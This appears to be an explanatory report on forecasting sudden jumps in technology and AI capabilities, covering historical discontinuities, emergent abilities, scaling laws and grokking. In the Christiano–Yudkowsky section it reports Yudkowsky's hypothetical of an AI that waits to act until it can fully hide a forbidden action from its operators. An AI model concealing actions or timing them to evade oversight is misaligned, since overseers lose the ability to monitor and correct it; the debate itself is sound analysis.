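| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

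Measuring jumps in years of prior progress exaggerates them in slow trends and hides them in fast ones. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 145,000. A model that raised the horizon from one hour to eight overnight would be only 21 months ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count. The study found no ten-year jump in chess programs or image recognition, but this is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in any way that matters to developers or regulators.

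The size of a jump also depends on the curve the forecaster extends. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential curve fitted to British warships. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola then failed badly, since by Grace's account nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

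Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They collected suggestions from the public and chose measures on which the suggested inventions might stand out. Even in these trends, large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average, and they occurred at a rate of about 0.1% a year per trend.

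The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged, mostly from Wikipedia's own articles, that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the list, seemed big to him. He assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. Leaving out printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, so he put the yearly chance at about 1% for a technology that jumps at all and about 0.1% for one picked at random. That matches AI Impacts' rate, but partly by luck, since the "third" is a guess. For AI he raised the figures to a 30% chance of ever jumping and 2% a year if it does, and admitted he had no principled way of choosing them.

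Grace also found that 15 of the trends in the study changed their rate of growth sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. A forecaster who has just seen a jump therefore has reason to consider that it may be the start of faster growth. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

### Faster trends behind a threshold

Base rates give every year the same probability of a jump. For two of the ten jumps, a forecaster with the right measurements could have made a better prediction than base rates allow.

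AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the fastest Atlantic crossing of 1884 at 18.6 knots. By 1909 the record liner averaged about 26 knots. A straight line through those two speeds gives 29 knots for 1919. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at 106 knots.

Aeroplanes had become fast gradually. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners reached only in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, which isn't a substantial jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes gained speed much faster than ships did, but the Atlantic speed record showed none of these gains until aeroplanes could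 fly far enough to cross, and then showed them all at once.

The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern, and in its case elementary physics gives the size of the jump too. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so like a thrown stone it can go far only if it goes fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance

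R = v²/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, or √(gR/2). For 1,600 miles this comes to about 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane to have crossed by 1945 managed 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could cross at all was bound to beat that record more than twentyfold.

The hidden trend was also measurable. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket reached a height of about 175 kilometres. A projectile that can rise that high can travel about twice as far horizontally, or 350 kilometres, at roughly 2,500 knots. Rockets were already almost nine times as fast as the best transatlantic aeroplane, and needed to become another 2.7 times faster to have the range. The Soviet R-7 achieved that range in August 1957, flying at about 10,000 knots, and cut the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

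In general, forecasters can look for a coming jump by finding a rival method that is improving faster than the record holder, identifying the threshold that keeps it out of the record, and measuring how quickly it is approaching that threshold. Suppose the established method scores 100 and improves by 2% a year, while the rival scores 20 and improves by 20%. The rival overtakes after about ten years. If it is usable by then, the record grows faster from that point but does not jump. If a threshold keeps it out until year 20, it enters with a score of 767 against the established method's 149, and the record jumps about fivefold. Each further year of delay makes the jump about 18% larger.

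Grace thinks that someone watching both trends could plausibly have forecast the missile's jump. But this explanation came decades afterwards, and nobody has counted the rival methods that stalled below their threshold, so we don't know how often forecasting this way would succeed. It also requires the forecaster to guess which rival method will matter while that method is still useless for the job.

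### Theory that misled, and theory that came late

In superconductivity, a forecaster who trusted the accepted theory would have done worse than one who extended the line. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1911, when researchers found the effect in mercury at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), the record for that temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1957 physicists adopted a theory that explained why superconductivity happens, and they took it to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around that temperature. The next year YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a related material, passed 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

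A straight-line extrapolation would have greatly underestimated this jump, but it would at least have predicted that the record would keep rising. The supposed ceiling was based on the assumption that vibrations in the crystal bind the electrons into pairs, and the new ceramics apparently bind them in some other way. The theory was well tested on the materials physicists knew, but using it to forecast the record also meant assuming that nobody would find a different kind of material. No measurement on the old materials could support that assumption.

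Theory was most useful in predicting nuclear weapons, although it came late. Over a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, a jump that could not have been predicted from the earlier trend. Physicists learned of nuclear fission only at the end of 1938. Fission raised the possibility of a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes more than one other to split, but this requires a critical mass of material. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams of uranium-235. Their figure was too low by a factor of nearly a hundred, but they were right that a bomb was feasible and would be vastly more powerful than any other. Only people who knew their argument could foresee the jump, and they had about five years'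 notice.

Closer to the threshold, physicists could forecast much more precisely. If each neutron in a pile of uranium produces k new ones on average, a steady source of neutrons is multiplied by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The neutron count rises steeply as k approaches 1, but its reciprocal falls in a straight line to zero. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago knew from this theory to track the reciprocal as they built the first reactor in 1942, and by extending the line they predicted to within about a layer of bricks when the reactor would sustain a chain reaction.

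### Warning signs before a tipping point

Fermi knew exactly which threshold he was approaching. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that requires far less knowledge. It applies to systems that stay near one state for a long time and then tip into another, such as a clear lake that turns murky as fertiliser washes into it.

Far from its tipping point, the lake recovers quickly after a storm. As the tipping point gets closer, the forces that restore it weaken and it recovers more slowly. The simplest model of this is

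x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the lake's distance from its normal state and a is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. Each step multiplies the existing variance V of x by a² and adds the noise's variance, s². Once V stops changing, V = a²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − a²).

| a | Steps until a disturbance has halved | Variance relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
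| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next, equals a, so it rises too. An observer can track both without knowing what is about to tip the lake or how.

Vasilis Dakos and colleagues reported in 2008 that autocorrelation had risen before all eight of the ancient climate shifts they studied. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published a better test, because they caused the change themselves by gradually adding predatory bass to a lake. They saw warning signs more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

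False alarms are a serious problem. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) simulated systems that tipped purely by chance, with no approaching threshold. Among the runs that tipped, the usual statistics gave more false alarms than they should have. Researchers likewise select ancient climate cases because a shift occurred, so eight successes out of eight are weaker evidence than they seem. Variance can also rise for a harmless reason. If storms become twice as strong, the variance quadruples even though the lake is no nearer to tipping.

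Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen (2010), however, found no such warning in Greenland ice cores before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had pushed the climate from one state to the other. There is also no warning when a large shock tips a system that is still far from its threshold, or when conditions change faster than the system can respond. Sparse data can hide a warning. When a is 0.9, successive measurements are so alike that fifty of them give about as accurate an estimate of the variance as five independent ones would, with a typical error of around 60%.

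None of this would have helped with Atlantic crossings, because the ships were not about to tip into a new state. A different technology overtook them. AI capabilities have no normal state to return to either, so a forecaster would have to study how models scatter around the trend line, and METR's revised data set has only 33 models. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, suggests borrowing another signal, which the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. In Sornette's model, growth accelerates towards a critical date, but it alternates between speeding up and pausing. Each of these cycles is typically between 2.2 and 2.9 times shorter than the last. The model gives a range of dates, so its forecasts can be proved wrong. But it has seven parameters, and Runchey did not fit it to METR's time horizons because the series is too short.

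### Competition or insight

Forecasters disagree about which of these histories AI will resemble. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a fairly smooth path. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period, which means growth of 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful, because developers compete to make useful systems and won't leave such an opportunity unused for long. Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, although their brains are similar. Christiano doesn't think this counts against his view, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, and traits nobody is optimising often change abruptly.

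Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, accepts that a powerful AI will be preceded by a slightly worse one, but denies that the earlier system must be almost as useful. It may contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the effect. An hour before the Chicago nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but produced nothing of note. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing methods but still broke the trend in playing strength. Thresholds in an AI's surroundings matter too, since an AI that can hide only 95% of a forbidden action from its operators has a reason to wait and act once it can hide all of it. Yudkowsky also expects regulation to limit early AI's effect on economic output, so output could stay on trend until some insight produces a far more general system.

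The technological record partly supports both views. As Christiano's argument implies, Grace counted 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, against 0.7 for all other measures, and features that are not the main point of an activity jumped more than its overall performance. Nuclear weapons also fit his argument in one respect, because they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. But that price mattered little to anyone in 1945, so a smooth trend in the measure that buyers pay for was little reassurance. Aeroplanes before 1919 are an intermediate case, because armies were buying them and manufacturers were improving them steadily, yet the Atlantic record still jumped. Competition seems to smooth the quantities people are paying to improve, while narrower measures with a threshold can still jump. It is unclear whether an AI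 just short of a dangerous threshold would be worth enough for developers to build, sell and study it first.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question that they disagreed on and that would be resolved soon. They chose AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gives an 8% chance that an AI would win gold under contest conditions at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. He put the chance of bronze or silver at about 20%. Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance of gold.

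An AI won gold in 2025, the last of those years. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points after two to three days of computing, which earned a silver and was one point short of gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the company's 2025 model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, scoring 35 of 42 points, and that the Olympiad's graders marked its answers. OpenAI announced the same score, and according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* its model worked without tools or internet access. A commenter on the forecast reports that Christiano confirmed the loss.

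Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so by the usual rule for weighing forecasters, his credibility relative to Christiano's should double. If no AI had won, Christiano's credibility relative to Yudkowsky's would have risen by only about 10%. One doubling is modest evidence, and both had considered gold unlikely. Christiano had said in advance that a win would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. But he had also said that the bet would provide little evidence about extrapolation, because there was hardly any trend to extend, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in programs that prove theorems.

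The win was also a smaller jump than the medal suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's problems were unusually easy by Olympiad standards and no harder than ones AI systems had already solved. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and neither company's model solved it. With a more typical set of problems, the same models might have won a silver medal or a more impressive gold. Epoch AI thinks the models had mainly become more reliable, since they submitted one answer to each of the five problems and every proof was complete.

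## Steady improvement that a test shows as a jump

At the 2025 Olympiad, the cutoff between silver and gold made a modest gain in reliability look like a jump. Many AI benchmarks have similar cutoffs, because they give full marks for a correct answer and none for a nearly correct one. So when a score jumps, the model may have changed abruptly, or it may have improved steadily until its answers began to pass.

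### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected the cases that started the debate. It plotted published scores against training compute to find tasks on which models did no better than chance up to some scale and much better beyond it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2·10^22 operations. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better. Some ways of using a model followed the same pattern. For example, asking a model to write out intermediate steps before answering helped only above about 10^23 operations.

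On the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. A forecaster who trusted the design explanation would have been as wrong as one who extended the flat trend in GPT-3's scores.

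Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, but suspected that scoring was partly responsible for the jumps. On six of the tasks, the models' loss on the correct answer fell at scales where the score stayed flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation at best, because several of their examples were classification tasks, where answers cannot earn partial credit. They also could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

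### How an all-or-nothing score produces a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the suspicion into a formula. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n tokens right with probability

P = pⁿ

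For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, accuracy per token rises by less than a third, but the share of correct answers rises twelvefold. That share rises more steeply when answers are longer.

A forecaster can predict this jump by measuring the loss. Since the loss per token is −ln p, the formula becomes P = e^(−n·loss). Suppose the loss on these answers falls by two thirds whenever compute grows tenfold, and that a model has just reached an accuracy of 0.7 per token. A model with a tenth of its compute would get 0.002% of whole answers right, and this one gets 3%. A straight line through those two scores, with compute on a logarithmic axis, predicts 6% after the next tenfold increase. Extending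 the trend in loss instead predicts 30%, and 67% after the increase following that. Both methods extend a straight line, but the mechanism shows that the line to extend is the logarithm of the loss, which falls steadily with the logarithm of compute.

GPT-3's scores allow a rough back-test. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for versions with about 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. According to the formula, −ln P is proportional to the loss, so the length of the answer doesn't matter. Between the two smaller models, −ln P falls from 4.6 to 2.5. If it continues to fall as the same power of model size, the largest model should score 72%. A straight line through the two smaller models' scores, with size on a logarithmic axis, gives 32%. The forecast from the loss is much closer to the actual 80%, but it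 was made in hindsight and relies on two points. If the smallest model had scored 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast would have been 81%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting the wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got more answers completely right than expected by chance. As the formula implies, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

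Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of the 39 scoring rules they examined, only four had produced an ability that a researcher had labelled emergent, and two of these accounted for over 92% of the cases. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The 92% would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those two rules anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues found stronger evidence when they rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

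Researchers have also created jumps deliberately. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily as they got larger, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps seen in language models. Some jumps could also be due to chance, because about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations, any of which might happen to look like a jump.

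Later work suggests that some jumps are real, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three started to improve only once the loss on general text had fallen below a threshold. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that repeated training runs fall into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, which a scoring rule cannot explain. The scoring rule is therefore a good explanation for jumps on tasks that require long, exact answers, but a weaker one for jumps on multiple-choice tests.

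### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

The formula suggests forecasting in two stages. In the first, the forecaster uses a scaling law to predict a future model's loss from its compute. In the second, the forecaster converts that loss into a score with a curve fitted to existing models, often

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k·(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b the score from guessing, a the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ the loss at which it has made half that gain, and k the steepness of the rise. Models of different sizes with the same loss tend to get similar scores, so the forecaster can fit the second curve to snapshots saved during a single training run.

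Errors in the first stage have a limited effect, at least under the all-or-nothing formula. A 10% error in the forecast loss per token shifts the predicted share of correct answers by at most about 4 percentage points, whatever the length of the answer. The second stage is a bigger problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested it alone by giving the S-shaped curve the true future loss. The curve still missed by an average of 3.6 points across 66 tasks, even though scores in these experiments did not vary much. On the ten benchmarks with separate results, always guessing a task's average score would have missed by only 5.5 points. The curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on repeats of familiar training runs.

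The second stage also requires models that score above chance. If every existing model scores at chance, a forecaster cannot estimate L₀ or k from the data and needs some way to detect progress that the test does not show.

### Detecting very low success rates

One way to detect small improvements is to let a model try the same problem many times. A test of 100 questions, each attempted once, cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.01% from zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling answers to measure very low success rates. It showed that small models were improving consistently on tasks where ordinary tests detected almost no progress, and that this improvement followed a scaling law for performance on the task.

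The method needs a lot of computing time when successes are rare. Estimating a success rate with a typical error of about 10% takes about 100 successes, however low the rate is, and at a rate of one in ten thousand that means about a million attempts. The method is also of little use for multiple-choice tests, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Measurements made with it also showed that some abilities grow at an accelerating pace that the standard scaling law cannot fit. For those abilities, a forecaster could measure early progress accurately and still underestimate later progress.

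### Borrowing evidence from other model families

A developer typically releases only three to five sizes of a model, so a steep but continuous rise between two sizes looks like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) filled the gaps with 77 models from 21 families.

First they collected the models' scores on standard benchmarks and looked for the weighted averages that captured most of the differences between models. Three such averages accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a measure of general capability, for nearly 80%. Next they checked that these measures grow in proportion to the logarithm of compute within each family. For the first measure the fit was close, with compute explaining more than 90% of the variation in each family with comparable training methods. Finally they fitted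 an S-shaped curve from the measures to the harder task. In symbols,

S = ν + θ·log C

σ⁻¹(E) = α + β·S

where C is compute, S the list of capability measures, E the error rate on the harder task and σ⁻¹ the function that straightens an S-shaped curve. The numbers ν and θ differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute, while α and β are the same for all.

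Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to accurately predict how stronger models would do on several supposedly emergent tasks. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the method predicts better than scaling laws based on compute or the number of parameters.

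However, these predictions start from the stronger model's own scores on simpler benchmarks, so they show that its performance on hard tasks was consistent with its other abilities. Forecasting a model that does not exist yet requires first predicting its capability measures, and ν and θ are unknown for a new model family. Ruan and colleagues did publish their fitted curves in advance so that others could test them on later models, which most studies in this area have not done.

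Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the relation between compute and scores holds over time. They gathered results for several thousand models released between 2022 and 2026 and estimated, for each amount of compute, the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute fitted this upper boundary well. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period still held in the next, with the share of new models above it less than two percentage points from the intended 2%. On hard mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising as developers got more out of the same compute. The periods after the first were only three months long, and the tests covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had used, so they provide little evidence about how well the curve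 predicts larger models.

### Finetuning to see an ability early

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the hardest case, in which every available model still scores at chance. Finetuning is further training on examples of one task. They found that a finetuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than a model that sees only a few examples in its instructions. With more finetuning examples, the improvement began at a still smaller scale.

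They describe the score as flat until the loss falls to a point E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

The point E depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

The forecaster finetunes small models on subsets of various sizes, fits both formulas at the same time, and extends the second one down to the handful of examples an ordinary user would put in the instructions. The value of E at that number of examples is the forecast of where the ability will appear without finetuning.

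Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the stronger snapshots to find out how early the method could have worked. It could predict the ability from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on school mathematics problems, 2.3 times less on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, the MMLU result gives about a year's notice. OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's programming score over a thousandfold increase in compute, but it started from models that could already solve some of the problems.

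The allowed error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all three Llama 2 models had success rates below 0.2%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 lower than that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the predicted model size almost threefold, though many of their errors were much smaller. They could not check the APPS forecast, because it applies to a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2. Their other predictions were back-tests on abilities that had already appeared.

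The method predicts when a score will start to rise, but not how fast it will rise afterwards. No one knows why finetuning shifts the starting point. It may reveal knowledge the model already has, or it may speed up a change inside the model. Until forecasters know which, they can't tell where the method will stop working. It is likely to work poorly for agents that must combine many skills, since training on one narrow task may not teach them to do so.

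### Why these forecasts often fail

Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast than they look. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's probabilities are converted into a score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On about 90% of questions in a science test, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they considered only the available options and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, only 40% of questions showed so strong a correlation. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relation further.

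Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model assigns 0.4 to the correct option. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is split evenly over three wrong options, at 0.2 each, but incorrectly if all 0.6 is on one of them. A model can even go from right to wrong as its probability on the correct option rises, for example from 0.35 to 0.4, if one wrong option rises from 0.3 to 0.5. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question, and those probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct option.

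The Brier score does not solve this, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. It made LaMDA's jumps look smooth in 2023, but a smooth curve can still be hard to extend. This also helps explain why the evidence on multiple-choice tests is mixed.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined how well loss predicts scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose in an S-shape that is hard to extend from its early part. Most tasks were therefore unpredictable by this method, but only the S-shaped group resembles an emergent ability.

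Some of the failures depend on how researchers run the experiment. In Lourie and colleagues' comparison, one common-sense test showed an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that gave the models a different number of answer choices. A reading test showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure the loss also matters. Models trained on one collection of web text appeared better on a conversation test than models trained on another when researchers measured the loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

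The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models and might be higher with better methods. It applies to single tasks, and averages over dozens of tasks follow clearer trends. A capabilities index can therefore rise steadily while many of the abilities it combines do not, so its trend does not help a developer who needs to know about one dangerous ability.

### Better measurements of small models

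In 2026 several groups tried to get more information out of the models they already had. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps of the expert's solution well. The paper computes 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely, with extra weight on rare or uncertain tokens.

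Patel and colleagues used combinations of these measures to rank 18 models on difficult mathematics, science and programming tests. Their ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. They had learned the combination from other tests, so this was a fair trial on new tasks, but a correct ranking does not show how high the scores will be. In a separate experiment, they forecast the scores themselves, extrapolating over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods.

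Instead of choosing a curve, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on thousands of records of how scores had changed during earlier training runs. From the first fifth of a new run, it predicts the rest. Its average error was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for the S-shaped curve, even though the curve was given the true future loss. The broken scaling law, which allows for bends, was barely more accurate than the S-shaped curve.

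The losses, the smooth quantity beneath the score, explain only part of the network's success. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that was given past scores but no losses. On the ten benchmarks with separate results, its average error was 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the full network. Most of the improvement came from learning the shapes of score curves from many other runs. This is still extrapolation, from a large collection of past trends instead of one line, and it might not predict a jump unlike any in the training data.

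*Small-Scale Experiments* suggests that some past failures came from poor training of the small models. Small models are very sensitive to the settings developers choose, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, the researchers saw no scaling law at all. With 256, they obtained an accurate one from models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model of 268 million. The proportion of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 8% for the smallest models to 28% at 134 million parameters. Careless tuning therefore worsens the results of small models more than those of larger ones, which distorts the slope of the line. But even with careful tuning, small errors compounded when the researchers extrapolated the loss. Training small models better also improves only the first stage of the forecast, and does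 not make it easier to convert loss into scores.

### When only the whole task counts

Even if the scoring rule explains the jump, a critic can still argue that the jump is real. As Snell and colleagues point out, in many practical settings the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with nine of its ten digits correct is useless to the customer, and a program that almost breaks into a computer is useless to an attacker. If the share of a model's attacks that work rises from 3% to 35%, the danger has grown about twelvefold, even if accuracy per token rose smoothly.

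This objection is right about consequences, and calling the jump a "mirage" is misleading if it suggests that nothing important happened. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves say that the best scoring rule depends on what people want, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement has such thresholds. Their result concerns prediction, and it gives developers a reason to measure partial success in small models so that the jump in the harsh score does not surprise them.

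The harsh score is not always the right one either, because it usually counts single attempts. Under the same formula for ten-token answers, with attempts that are independent of one another, three people could see the jump at quite different times:

| Accuracy per token | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds | Ten in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 9% | almost never |
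| 0.70 | 3% | 94% | almost never |
| 0.90 | 35% | almost always | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | almost always | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | almost always | 90% |

An attacker who can try a hundred times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, gets most of the benefit of a model's improvement before its score on single attempts passes 3%. A company that needs ten correct results in a row gets little benefit until that score is close to 100%. A developer who watches only the benchmark would therefore warn about the attacker too late and overestimate how reliable the model would be for the company.

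The table overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because a model that fails a problem once often fails it every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's two-hour tasks. The formula also assumes one correct answer, which lets the developer measure how close the model came. But a working attack can take many forms, and a model might give little probability to the expert's version because it gives more to another that works just as well. For such tasks, which often have many steps, a developer would need to choose a measure of partial progress before the jump. Most of the smooth curves in this debate came from researchers who already knew where the jump was.

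## Skills that a network learns all at once

Some jumps remain even when researchers measure the loss instead of using an all-or-nothing score. They happen because training has built a new circuit, a group of connected parts of the network that together carry out one computation. A half-built circuit may barely improve the network's answers, so to predict the jump, a forecaster would have to find the circuit while it is still forming.

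### Grokking

Grokking is a network's delayed success on new examples. Researchers understand it best because they can examine the inner workings of the small networks that show it. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described it in *Grokking*, in networks trained on small, artificial datasets. Networks with smaller datasets needed more training before they succeeded on new examples.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind language models, to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to almost 100%. A straight line through the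 earlier scores would have predicted continued failure. The loss on new pairs also stayed high and then dropped sharply, so the jump was not caused by the way accuracy is scored.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotation, as one adds hours on a clock. With an angle w for each unit, it computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them:

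cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The network then gives each answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. If w were 1/113 of a full turn, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. The network instead adds up the scores from five larger values of w. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

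This explanation led to two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the visible jump. The restricted loss keeps only the five angles in the network's output and measures how well the unfinished circuit would do alone. The excluded loss removes those angles and tests the network on its training pairs, so it rises as the network relies less on memory.
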